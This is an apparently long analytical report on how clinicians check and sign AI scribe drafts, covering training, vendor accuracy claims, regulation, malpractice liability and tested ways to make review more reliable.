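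A nurse who trains colleagues to use the AI scribe knows that it tends to record planned actions as completed. He would be suspicious of a note that lists a heart tracing as "performed today", but if he wasn't at the visit, he can't tell whether anyone performed it. He doesn't sign notes and may never have read the rules on signatures.

A locum doctor who is clearing an absent colleague's unsigned notes may know those rules well. She knows that by signing she vouches that the notes are true and complete to the best of her knowledge. But she has never met the patients or used the scribe, so she has almost no basis for vouching. Training could teach her about the scribe, but she still wouldn't know what happened at the visits.

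### How much training clinicians get

The best figures on training come from British general practice. Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,005 GPs in January 2025 for *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*. A quarter of the GPs (249) used generative AI in their clinical work, and 95% of all respondents (953) had received no training on it from their employer.

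Stoiacovici and colleagues wrongly cite this result as 95% of users. The survey paper gives no separate figure for users, but only 52 respondents had received any training, so even if all 52 were users, 197 of the 249 users (79%) had none. GPs with training were more likely to use AI, so the share of users without training is between 79% and 95%.

The question may also have missed some training. About 59% of respondents were partners, who typically co-own their practice, or locums, and neither group has an employer in the usual sense. A GP who had taken an online course or a vendor's session could truthfully answer no. Most users relied on ChatGPT, and only 44 named the ambient scribe Heidi Health, so the survey provides little evidence about how vendors train people to use scribes. It also took place before NHS England told organisations in its guidance to train staff.

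GPs whose employers had banned generative AI were more likely to use it. This group included only 35 GPs, and some employers may have banned it because staff were already using it. Still, an employer that bans a tool is unlikely to teach staff how to check its drafts. In *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey from early 2024, 80% of 1,006 GPs said they needed more training to understand these tools.

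### Trust after an hour of training

Marquis, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Ambient Scribe Technology Experiences Among Emergency Physicians*, studied 16 volunteer doctors at four US emergency departments. All of them got licences for the scribe DAX Copilot and attended a mandatory one-hour training session with a company representative. Fourteen answered a survey after several months of use.

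Six of the 14 (42.9%) trusted the AI scribe's notes to be accurate. Among the eight who had worked with human scribes, six trusted those scribes' notes. The samples are so small that chance could easily explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the 42.9% runs from 22% to 69%.

Low trust isn't necessarily a problem, since a reviewer who expects errors has a reason to look for them. Nine of the 14 were satisfied with the scribe, so at least three liked it without trusting its accuracy, which is sensible when the tool only produces a draft.

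Their comments are more useful than the percentage because some describe where the tool fails. One doctor had trouble with noise, elderly patients and patients who answered by nodding. Another wrote that most emergency patients can't give a clear history, so the scribe produced a poor one that took a long time to edit. Only three of 13 found the scribe helpful for recording the physical examination.

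The doctors disagreed about the AI scribe. One called it as good as or better than most human scribes, while another found it inaccurate and did not trust it at all. Marquis and colleagues did not count errors in the notes, so readers cannot tell whose trust matched the tool's performance. They also don't report what the vendor taught in its hour of training, or whether the doctors understood what they were committing to by signing.

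### What vendors disclose

Vendors are an obvious source of information about a tool's errors, but they have a product to sell. The best-known dispute over their claims concerns Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' conditions and drafts notes. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the company advertised that its software did this work for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to".

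In a press release, Pieces Technologies (2023) said it had generated more than a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1%. It later advertised a rate below 1 per 100,000. If both rates are per summary, a million summaries would contain fewer than 1,000 severe hallucinations at the first rate and fewer than ten at the second.

Texas investigated Pieces' later claim under the state's consumer protection law. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) called the company's figures "likely inaccurate" and said they may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time.

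It is unclear how Pieces calculated its rate. The company told the trade press that it used a risk classification based on severity, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*. Neither those statements nor the attorney general's press release gives the number of summaries checked, identifies who checked them, or defines what counted as severe.

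A severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000 summaries is hard to demonstrate. To show it with 95% confidence, assessors would have to check about 300,000 random summaries and find no severe hallucinations. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours, and the assessors would have to recognise every severe hallucination they read. Pieces had enough summaries to check, since Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that it had produced more than 5.4 million by September 2024. But if the company relied on users to report errors, its count would exclude every error users missed.

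If Pieces advertises an accuracy figure, the settlement requires it to disclose what the figure means and how it calculated it, according to the terms quoted in Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024). Kelley Drye adds that the company can instead have an independent auditor substantiate the figure. *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024) reports that the state imposed no fine and that the duties run until 2029.

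Other terms are more useful to a reviewer. Pieces must give customers documentation of the product's intended purpose, its known limitations, and any misuse that makes errors more likely. It must also supply whatever users reasonably need to "monitor for patterns of inaccuracy". The attorney general said this would ensure that hospital staff understand how far to rely on the product. But the customer is the hospital, and the documentation doesn't help doctors signing summaries on the ward if it stays in the purchasing department.

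Pieces denies wrongdoing and says it stated its hallucination rate accurately. It told The HIPAA Journal that the agreement does not mention the safety of its products, and that the industry has no common system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by risk. It also accused the attorney general's office of misrepresenting the agreement. Because the two sides settled, the case doesn't establish whether the advertised rate was false.

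Even a correct rate would have helped little at sign-off, because a doctor who knows that severe hallucinations are extremely rare still doesn't know how often the summaries contain less serious errors, or which part to check first.

Some vendors publish more about their methods. Abridge, the scribe company in the Sharp lawsuit, explains how it grades statements that the conversation doesn't support. It classes such a statement as major if most clinicians would expect it to harm care if left uncorrected. It considers subtle errors, such as a slightly wrong dose, especially severe, and says errors that readers can easily recognise may count as less severe.

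That last rule relies partly on reviewers catching obvious errors. An obvious error can still harm the patient if reviewers miss it, and most of the physicians in the messaging simulation failed to deal with a misspelled drug name. A hospital that reads a vendor's rate of major errors should therefore ask whether the vendor has downgraded any errors because it expects clinicians to catch them.

TORTUS, a British vendor of AI scribes, describes its own framework for clinicians to review AI text and demonstrated the framework with GPT-4. The company also calls itself the safest supplier on the market. The GPT-4 test can't support that claim because it doesn't compare TORTUS with other suppliers. Doctors also can't assume that the test's results apply to the product in use today.

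Disclosures also go out of date, because any update could introduce a new kind of error. The terms Kelley Drye lists for Pieces don't specifically require the company to announce updates, although its duty to help users monitor inaccuracy might cover some of them.

### A general warning or a list of common errors

Many clinicians already know that AI makes mistakes. In the Romanian survey by Stoiacovici and colleagues, 73.2% of regular users and 77.1% of other staff were concerned about factual errors, so most of them would learn nothing new from another reminder that AI can be wrong. The regular users still didn't check every output, and the more trusting ones tended to check less.

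An experiment on diagnosis described by Sánchez also suggests that knowing a machine wrote something does little to protect readers from its errors. Physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. Labeling a draft as AI-written may therefore help people trace errors without making the reader more likely to notice them.

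William Small, who led the New York study of hospital course summaries, told Becker's Hospital Review that users need to know what types of error a tool makes, as well as that it makes errors. Stanford University (2026) reports that feedback on 100 summaries from its tool MedAgentBrief identified omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. A doctor who had heard mainly about hallucinations might correct the two summaries containing them but miss the omissions in 25.

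The table compares a general warning with what is known about three particular tools.

| What the reviewer knows | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| AI can make mistakes | Nowhere in particular |
| MedAgentBrief omits facts much more often than it invents them | The chart, for anything important that the summary lacks |
| Some emergency physicians found DAX Copilot weak on nodded answers and physical examinations | Questions the patient answered by gesture, and the examination section |
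| One scribe in the audit by Fox and colleagues left out diagnoses that the clinician had stated | The assessment, for a missing diagnosis |

A list for one tool may not suit another. Noise was a problem for some of the emergency physicians, but one of the Irish interns Bracken and colleagues interviewed was surprised that a loud pager and background noise added nothing false to a note by Heidi Health. This suggests that hospitals should base the list on their own tool in their own wards. It doesn't show that Heidi Health handles noise better, because the settings were also very different.

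Hospitals could also identify likely failures before clinicians start using a tool. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Gaudet-Blavignac and Lovis, 2026) adapted a method called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis to AI-generated clinical summaries. Analysts list the ways something can fail, work out the consequences of each, and rank the failures by importance. The results would be predictions, so a hospital would still need to compare them with the errors that actually occur.

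A list could make reviewers overlook everything that isn't on it. Sánchez reports a small eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. Prompts on an image differ from a list of common errors, but a doctor who has checked every item on a list could similarly feel finished too early. None of these studies tested whether a list helps reviewers catch more errors, so only argument supports using one.

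### Whether training helps reviewers find errors

The closest evidence comes from diagnosis. Sánchez searched the literature in July and August 2026 and found one randomised trial that bears on whether training protects physicians from wrong AI advice. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model when they wanted. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to receive either the model's normal suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases.

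The physicians who received the faulty suggestions reasoned less accurately, even though they had 20 hours of training, compared with the one hour required of the emergency physicians. No untrained physicians took part, so it is unclear how much the training reduced the effect, if at all.

To test training for sign-off, researchers would need to randomly assign clinicians to a course or no course and give everyone the same drafts with planted errors. They should count both the errors each group corrects and the correct statements it changes, because a course could make clinicians suspicious of everything. Sánchez's review describes no such trial, but it covers diagnosis, so a trial on checking notes could fall outside its scope.

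Stoiacovici and colleagues describe checking as a trainable behaviour. This is a reasonable hope, but they ran a survey and did not train anyone. Formal training and AI literacy were not independently associated with regular use of AI once they accounted for attitudes such as trust. That result doesn't show whether trained users find more errors.

Training could also lead clinicians to use AI more. Suppose a course raises a doctor's catch rate from 30% to 40% but also makes the doctor confident enough to sign 200 drafts a month instead of 100. If 5% of drafts contain an error, the number of signed drafts with an error rises from 3.5 to six a month. Some of the extra drafts replace notes in which the doctor would have made errors, so the record may not be worse overall. A hospital could not tell from the catch rate alone whether its records had become more or less accurate.

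### Reviewers who can't judge the content

Knowing the tool well doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the clinical knowledge to judge what it writes. In one Stanford summary, the software wrote that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the tablets to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A trainee might read this as an ordinary change of treatment and see no reason to ask why the patient still needed antibiotics.

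Qualified assessors disagreed about whether the omission in that summary mattered. One physician thought it was likely to cause moderate harm, while independent reviewers concluded that it posed no risk. A first-year doctor can hardly be expected to settle the question.

The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that a lack of expertise may stay hidden until the AI is wrong. According to Sánchez, when the AI's suggestions were correct, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly and very experienced readers 82.3%. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced readers did much better than the inexperienced ones. The AI was simulated and gave wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 test cases, far more often than a system in normal use would. But if AI-drafted records have a similar effect, a manager who watches trainees review mostly correct drafts could wrongly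 conclude that they review as well as consultants.

At the Irish hospital, the interns who write all the ward notes got a ten-minute demonstration of the scribe before the simulation. Afterwards, they named sensible things to check, including drug names, doses and vague follow-up dates. One liked that the scribe would record everything a more senior doctor told a patient about the risks of an operation. An intern who was present could check that the note matched the explanation, but might not know enough about the operation to notice if the senior doctor misspoke.

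Doctors who sign notes outside their specialty have a similar problem. A psychiatrist can confirm a potassium result by looking it up, but may not be able to judge whether the plan for the patient's kidneys makes sense. Sánchez suggests that checking an AI system's diagnostic conclusion requires much the same reasoning as reaching it independently. If this untested hypothesis is right, someone who could not have written the assessment in a note can't properly check it.

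### Whether reviewers lose the skill of checking

If AI scribes write most notes, experienced doctors may get out of practice and new doctors may never learn to write them. The only direct evidence of lost skill that Sánchez found comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible adenomas, growths that may become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They looked at 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, comparing those from the three months before the centres introduced it with those from the three months after.

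The share of these procedures in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors may have come to rely on the highlighting. But the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to use AI, and the patients or the season could also have made a difference. Three months is too short to show whether any loss would last.

Applying the colonoscopy findings to clinical notes relies on an analogy. Endoscopists practise looking for adenomas during every procedure, whereas doctors who write notes practise deciding what to include, which may or may not be the same skill as noticing what is missing from a draft. The study also involved experienced doctors, so it can't show what happens to people who never acquired the skill.

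However, AI scribes might make trainees better at judging whether a draft is right, if trainees hear the reasoning behind a plan and have more time with patients. Some of the Irish interns now finish their ward-round notes hours later, between interruptions, and it is doubtful that this teaches them much. The interns told Bracken and colleagues that doctors would have to say more aloud for a scribe to work, because teams leave much unspoken on rounds. One thought this would probably improve the rounds.

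Researchers could test both possibilities by having some trainees write their own notes for several months while others use an AI scribe, then giving both groups drafts with planted errors to review. Without such a test, hospitals are unlikely to notice a difference. Doctors who learned to write notes before AI scribes will be signing drafts for decades, and hospital-wide averages that include their results could hide a decline among newer colleagues.

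## Who is responsible when a signed note is wrong

Regulators and professional bodies hold the clinician who signs a note responsible for it, even though hospitals choose the AI scribe, train its users and set the schedules that determine how long clinicians have to check a draft.

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) states that responsibility for the quality and accuracy of AI summaries in the record "remains with the clinician". The Commission also warns that ambient scribes lack rigorous evidence on safety and performance, so clinicians are responsible for the output of tools whose reliability is not well established.

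NHS England makes the user of an AI scribe "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of anything added to the record. The user has to check every note "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", but NHS England doesn't specify how soon that is or how long the check should take. It repeated the position in a July 2026 letter to NHS leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, co-signed by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK. In the letter, NHS England also expects boards to ensure that staff are trained and that someone monitors the risks, including automation bias.

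State medical boards license and discipline US doctors. The North Carolina Medical Board (2018), in guidance it amended in January 2026, holds doctors "ultimately responsible" for their EHR entries and expects them to know the weaknesses of the system they use. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) takes a similar view of AI in general. Its 2024 guidance holds doctors responsible even when a hospital supplies the AI, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus*. In May 2026 the FSMB (2026) set up a group to draft recommendations or model guidelines for the boards, especially on AI that works with little or no direct supervision by a physician. The group may therefore pay less attention to AI scribes whose drafts a doctor signs.

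Signing a wrong note is not necessarily negligent or grounds for discipline by a medical board. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that doctors must meet the standard of care, the skill and care "ordinarily possessed and exercised by other reasonably careful and prudent physicians" in similar circumstances. In the messaging simulation, most physicians missed each planted error, so a doctor accused over a similar mistake could argue that most colleagues would have missed it too. The patient's lawyer could reply that the standard refers to careful physicians, and that many in the simulation were not careful.

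### What the law requires of the reviewer

Texas SB 1188, a law on AI and health records, took effect in September 2025. The bill originally included a broad duty to check AI output, which a House committee narrowed and a House amendment narrowed further.

| Version of the bill | Uses of AI covered | What the review had to do |
|---|---|---|
| As introduced | "Diagnostic or other purposes" | Ensure that the information is accurate for that patient before it enters the record |
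| House committee | Diagnostic purposes | Ensure that the data is "accurate and properly managed" |
| As enacted | Diagnostic purposes | Follow the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records |

The first version of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* would probably have covered ambient scribes. The enacted version may impose no duty on a clinician who uses AI only to write up visits. But a clinician who also uses AI to suggest diagnoses must review "all records created with artificial intelligence", which could include the scribe's notes.

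The amendment also changed what counts as a violation. Under the earlier wording, which required doctors to ensure accuracy, a doctor who read a draft carefully but missed a wrong dose might have broken the law. Under the final wording, the same doctor complies if the review was consistent with the board's standards. The state attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and up to $25,000 for a knowing or intentional one.

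California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a clinic uses generative AI to write to patients about their health. The message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a person. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message, according to the text published by FindLaw (2025). The Medical Board of California (2024) noted that legislators added this exemption by amendment.

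The exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone read each message. But the law does not define "read and reviewed", require a record of the review, or require the reviewer to know the patient. If the faulty replies in the messaging simulation had been sent to real patients in California, those patients could have received wrong advice without being told that AI wrote it, as long as the physicians had read the replies. The federal rule on machine translation at least specifies what skills the reviewer needs.

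The European Union's AI Act has more detailed requirements for oversight, but they probably don't cover most AI scribes. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital could not meet that duty just by telling doctors to check their notes.

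The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary clinical documentation. AI can also count as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs independent certification, or a safety component of one. A scribe that only drafts notes would normally fall outside both categories, but one that recommends treatment might not. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in regulated products, including a scribe that counts as a medical device.

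### Why many scribes are not medical devices

Regulators could take some of the burden off reviewers by requiring stricter checks of the software before doctors use it. Medical-device law requires such checks for many products, but it doesn't cover most AI scribes.

In Great Britain, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. Regulators infer the purpose from the instructions, labelling and advertising. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) applies this test to nine examples. A scribe that suggests diagnoses is a medical device, but a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not, nor is software that drafts a discharge summary from the patient's record.

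Marketing alone can make an AI scribe a medical device. In one example, a scribe works identically to an ordinary summarising product but counts as a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". Its drafts would contain the same errors, and reviewers would have the same difficulty finding them.

All five of the MHRA's examples of products that aren't medical devices involve a clinician who reviews the output. The MHRA says it excludes these products because their purpose is administrative, so it isn't claiming that review makes them safe. But review matters more when the device rules don't apply. An instruction to check every draft works much like a warning, which the MHRA ranks as the weakest way to reduce risk. It tells manufacturers to design hazards out first.

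The guidance reversed a stricter position. According to SSLMCs, which represents GPs in Surrey and Sussex, NHS England said in June 2025 that any scribe that summarises consultations needed at least Class 1 medical device status. Stanciuc reports that 27 scribes were in use across the health service in England by August 2026, and that the MHRA had classified none of them as devices.

The Royal College of Physicians objects that the software provides decision support "in all but name" when its summaries inform doctors' decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Other critics say the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess, according to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the technology industry's trade body, techUK, welcomed the clarity of the ruling.

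The MHRA compares scribes with programs that reproduce a medical text on a screen, which aren't medical devices even if a doctor uses the text to make a diagnosis. This reasoning is easier to accept for software that only copies text than for a language model, which can add a diagnosis that nobody mentioned.

Device status might also achieve less than the critics hope. Only devices in Class IIa or above need certification from an outside body, so a Class I scribe could have reached clinics without it. Device status may matter more after an error, because makers of medical devices must monitor their products in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA, as NHS England explains. These duties don't apply to a scribe that isn't a device, although suppliers to the NHS must still meet its clinical safety standard.

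Australia draws a similar line but treats unintended output differently. The Commission says the Therapeutic Goods Administration, the country's device regulator, generally doesn't regulate administrative scribes. But a scribe may need registration as a device if it suggests a diagnosis that the clinician never mentioned to the patient, even if its maker didn't intend it to. Britain's MHRA holds that unintended outputs don't by themselves give a product a new purpose. A hallucinated diagnosis could therefore raise questions about a product's legal status in Australia but not in Britain.

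Regulators and hospitals can also lose track of what a product does. According to the Victorian Department of Health's *Ambient AI scribes advisory* (2026), vendors may add scribe features to existing software through an update, which could bypass the checks a hospital makes when it buys a new product. A clinician could then become responsible for AI drafts from software that the hospital assessed before the scribe features were added.

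The question is still partly open in England. Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026) reports that the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates patient safety problems, has launched an investigation into the technology.

### A US proposal to remove two safeguards

In the US, the federal health IT office sets rules for certifying EHRs. HealthDay (2026) reports that the office has proposed dropping two requirements relevant to review. One requires developers to test their products with clinicians. The other requires "model cards", which explain how an AI tool was built, tested and meant to work.

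The testing requirement affects reviewers because most of them sign drafts in an EHR. If the screen makes a medication list hard to read, a doctor is more likely to miss a wrong drug on it. Leigh Burchell of Altera Digital Health, an EHR developer, interprets the proposal as still requiring companies to test but no longer requiring them to report the results. If she is right, hospitals would mainly lose evidence about the tests.

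Reviewers could in principle use model cards to learn where a tool tends to fail. The government says few clinicians have used them, and supporters of the proposal argue that the old rules burden developers. The American Hospital Association and the American College of Physicians want to keep the transparency requirement. Since the cards were meant for AI tools that advise clinicians, a scribe that only writes notes might never have needed one. Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher and one of Biro's co-authors, told reporters that there was already "no safeguard in place" to vet scribes at the federal level.

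Public comment on the proposed rules closed in February 2026. The rules were still a proposal in mid-May, and the health IT office declined to comment while the process continued.

### Malpractice claims over AI-drafted notes

Healthcare Dive found no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes, though Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, told the publication "that doesn't mean there are zero". Malpractice cases can take years, and a claim that settles early may never become public. The Sharp HealthCare lawsuit concerns consent to recording, not an injury caused by a wrong note.

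According to *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes* in the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, a patient would have to prove that the AI made a clinically significant error, that the physician failed to correct it, that the resulting documentation fell below the standard of care, and that the error harmed the patient.

Suppose a doctor signs a note that wrongly lists a blood-pressure tablet as current, and the patient's cough continues for another two months. The patient can easily show that the note was wrong, but will find it harder to show that the next doctor relied on it, that stopping the tablet explained the cough, or that a careful doctor would have noticed the error. If the patient told the next doctor about the tablet anyway, the error may have caused no harm.

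The doctor's checking habits could affect the third step. According to Healthcare Dive, the Texas Medical Liability Trust, a malpractice insurer, warns that doctors may put less effort into reviewing notes as they come to rely on scribes, and may rubber-stamp them. A log showing that a doctor signed a long note within seconds would help a patient's lawyer, though it would not prove negligence by itself.

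### The argument over blaming the signer

One argument for holding signers responsible is that they know the most about the visit. Bala writes that a proofreader checks whether the words are correct, while a physician checks whether they are true, "and only a physician can". Patients can often check whether the note is true too, but they usually see it after it has been signed. The vendor can't know that the doctor saw a swollen ankle or meant to prescribe a different drug.

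The other argument is that a hurried doctor would have less reason to check the draft if the vendor paid for every missed error. Clear responsibility also makes everyone involved less likely to assume that someone else has read it.

In 2024, Lawton and colleagues named the opposing argument when they warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks" who absorb the blame for AI failures they could not realistically detect. Preston and colleagues, including Tom Lawton, apply similar reasoning to AI scribes in a commentary. They argue that making someone formally responsible for a note doesn't make that person's review effective. They also cite research from several industries suggesting that neither training nor accountability is a viable way to overcome overreliance on automation.

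The catch rates give this argument considerable support. Only one of the 20 physicians in the messaging simulation corrected all four errors. Under a rule that treats every missed error as a personal failing, the other 19 failed, but replacing any one of them with a colleague would probably have made little difference.

However, no real patient could sue over the simulated messages. Zhou and colleagues' study of dictated notes better tests whether responsibility makes doctors careful, because those physicians were signing real records. They still missed about half of the significant errors that reached them, so responsibility did not make their review reliable. They might have caught even fewer without it, but no study here compares reviewers under different liability rules.

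Much depends on which errors count as ones a clinician couldn't realistically detect. A doctor can't detect a missing allergy if the patient mentioned it to someone else and the software left it out of the chart summary. But in the simulation, every physician could read the patient's message, which contained the signs of ketoacidosis, and most still missed them. Supporters of signer responsibility can point out that the information was on the screen, while opponents can reply that review has to work as a safeguard with the attention clinicians actually have.

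Both points can be right, because blame has to be fair and prevent errors. It seems fair to hold a doctor responsible for signing a false statement about something they said minutes earlier, but that doesn't mean the threat of blame will prevent many such errors.

A rough calculation shows how weak the threat of a malpractice claim might be. Suppose a doctor signs 4,000 AI-drafted notes a year, and 5% of the drafts contain a serious error, close to the rate in the UC Davis ratings. If careful review catches half of these 200 errors and skimming catches none, skimming leaves 100 more serious errors in the record each year. If one in 1,000 (an invented figure) of those errors leads to a successful claim, a doctor who skims can expect one extra successful claim every ten years. Careful review would add about 67 hours of work every year if it took one more minute per note.

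Doctors lose time to checking notes every day, but they may never be sued. Some fear being sued far more than these numbers justify, and many check carefully because they care about their patients. Still, the calculation suggests hospitals can't rely on liability alone to make doctors spend the extra minute checking.

### Sharing liability with hospitals and vendors

Even when the signer is responsible for a wrong note, someone else may have to pay. According to NHS England's guidance, the hospital trust or primary care provider may have a *non-delegable duty* to the patient, which means it can't escape liability by giving the task to someone else. If nobody can establish which party is liable, or the supplier has too little insurance, the claim may fall to the trust, though the trust can still take legal action against the supplier. NHS England calls this area of law "complex and largely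 uncharted" and notes there is little case law.

This arrangement helps patients because they may not have to prove whether the software, the doctor or the hospital caused the error before they receive compensation. The organisations can argue about the cause afterwards.

There are good reasons to make vendors pay for some of the harm that wrong notes cause. Biro and colleagues note that vendors are usually best placed to describe a product's technical performance but differ widely in what they disclose. Most US health care organisations may be unable to test the tools themselves, and a doctor in a small practice is even less likely to discover that an update has made the scribe worse at recording allergies. Having to pay would give vendors more reason to find such faults before release.

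One way to divide responsibility is to ask who could most easily have prevented the error. The table applies this idea to four hypothetical cases and does not describe current law.

| Cause of the error | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The draft lists a tablet that the patient has just told the doctor they stopped taking | The doctor who signed |
| A software update makes the scribe leave out diagnoses in hundreds of notes | The vendor |
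| A clinic's own template adds the same false sentence to every note | The clinic |
| A doctor has to sign summaries for patients they have never met, with no time to open their charts | The hospital |

Real errors often have more than one cause. In the second case, a doctor who remembered the diagnosis could also have restored it. To divide the blame, investigators would need the original draft and the software version, which are often missing. Such a rule would still keep doctors responsible for facts they can easily check, without blaming them for every fault in the product.

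Hospitals and vendors can also divide the cost by contract. NHS England advises hospitals to set out each side's responsibilities and liability clearly, including what happens if a hospital writes its own templates. A contract can include an *indemnity clause*, in which one party promises to cover certain losses of the other. For example, a vendor could promise to reimburse a hospital for claims caused by a software fault.

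How much an indemnity clause protects the hospital depends on its terms. Suppose a patient wins $200,000 because a signed note omitted an allergy that the AI scribe failed to record. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at $50,000, the hospital or its insurer still pays $150,000. The vendor might pay nothing if the clause excludes errors that the user should have caught. Every error in a signed note has passed a reviewer, so the vendor could invoke that exclusion almost every time.

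Castro mentions vendors "whose terms limit liability" but gives no example of a clause. Hospitals that negotiate an indemnity should therefore check whether it covers errors that a clinician failed to notice. They should also check whether the vendor could afford to pay, since an indemnity from an uninsured start-up may be worth little.

A California bill, AB 1979, would require health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can exercise independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. The California Nurses Association sponsored it. The Medical Board of California lists the EHR company Epic as an opponent, and lists the California Hospital Association and Kaiser Permanente as opposed unless the bill is amended. The bill was still pending at the time of the board's August 2026 analysis, and the board was neutral on it.

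The duty might not cover ordinary scribes, however. It applies to systems that produce a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis" used in clinical decisions. A clinic could argue that its scribe only summarises conversations, much as manufacturers in Britain can argue that their scribes aren't medical devices. If a court accepted this argument, a clinic could give its doctors ten seconds to check each note without breaching this part of the bill, and the doctors would still be responsible for what they signed.

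## Ways to make review more reliable

Health systems and software companies can improve the draft, redesign the screen or give reviewers more than a few minutes, whereas the threat of blame changes none of these. They can also add a second check by software or a colleague. Researchers have tested several such remedies, mostly in small studies or simulations, but none of the studies described below counted the errors left in real signed records.

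### Links, marks and shorter drafts

Checking a statement against a chart is slow, probably because the reviewer has to find the right entry first. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians checked 13,290 statements from hospital course summaries against the patients' notes. Three clinicians judged each statement, and the work took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgement. If each sentence in a draft linked to its source, reviewers could skip much of the search.

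A link from a drafted sentence to its source can still mislead. For the thumb splint, the link would have led to the doctor's original proposal, which looks like proof despite the later retraction. A link to an out-of-date medication list would likewise seem to confirm that the patient still takes a tablet they have stopped. Links also don't help reviewers notice facts the draft leaves out, because there is no sentence to link from.

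In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports for patients with chronic diseases. The screen showed each section beside a chart of the data it described, such as blood pressure readings. The physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the content and found one minor problem and nothing dangerous. They still checked everything and rated the time saved at 4.79 on a ten-point scale, where 5 meant no difference from writing the report themselves. Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox", because doctors who answer for the whole report have to verify all of it, however accurate the draft is.

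These were the physicians' impressions of time, not measurements. The layout scored 5.08 for making information easy to find, which the researchers call strong, but existing practice scored nearly the same. Nobody planted errors in the reports, so the pilot can't show whether the charts helped physicians catch more of them. Verifying everything is good for patients but disappointing for a clinic that bought the software to save time.

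Software could also mark the passages most likely to be wrong, but reviewers may then treat unmarked text as already checked. In the eye-tracking study, when breast-screening readers had the AI's prompts, they found fewer of the cancers it had missed. Similarly, a mark on a doubtful dose could draw attention away from an unmarked error nearby.

Shorter drafts take less time to read and contain fewer statements to check. But shortening a draft means leaving more out, and the software already omits important facts. It is therefore safer to cut repetition and generic advice than to shorten a patient's history.

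### Editing by hand or by instruction

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of answering patients. Nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another directly edited a GPT-4o draft, and a third could revise the draft only by telling the AI what to change. Other doctors in the group then rated the 432 answers without knowing how their colleagues had written them.

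| Method | Average time per answer | Average time if the doctor changed the draft | Drafts changed | Harmful ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | 52.0 seconds | Not applicable | Not applicable | 14 |
| Editing directly | 27.9 seconds | 50.2 seconds | 34 of 144 (23.6%) | 7 |
| Instructing the AI | 46.4 seconds | 85.3 seconds | 51 of 144 (35.4%) | 5 |

The doctors found instructing the AI the least physically and mentally demanding method, but it was slow when a draft needed changes. They gave 134 instructions for 51 answers, and after each instruction they had to check whether the AI had done what they meant.

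Sharma and colleagues report that editing by instruction also introduced occasional technical errors and ambiguities, but raters still judged the finished answers slightly less harmful than the directly edited ones. The interface showed additions in green and deletions in red. Any tool that edits by instruction needs a similar display, because a model instructed to change one sentence may also alter another.

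One draft wrongly told patients that surgeons don't put a needle in the eye. One doctor edited the draft directly and wrote that surgeons do use needles for some steps. Another doctor told the AI to remove the sentence, which removed the false statement but also the direct answer to the patient's question.

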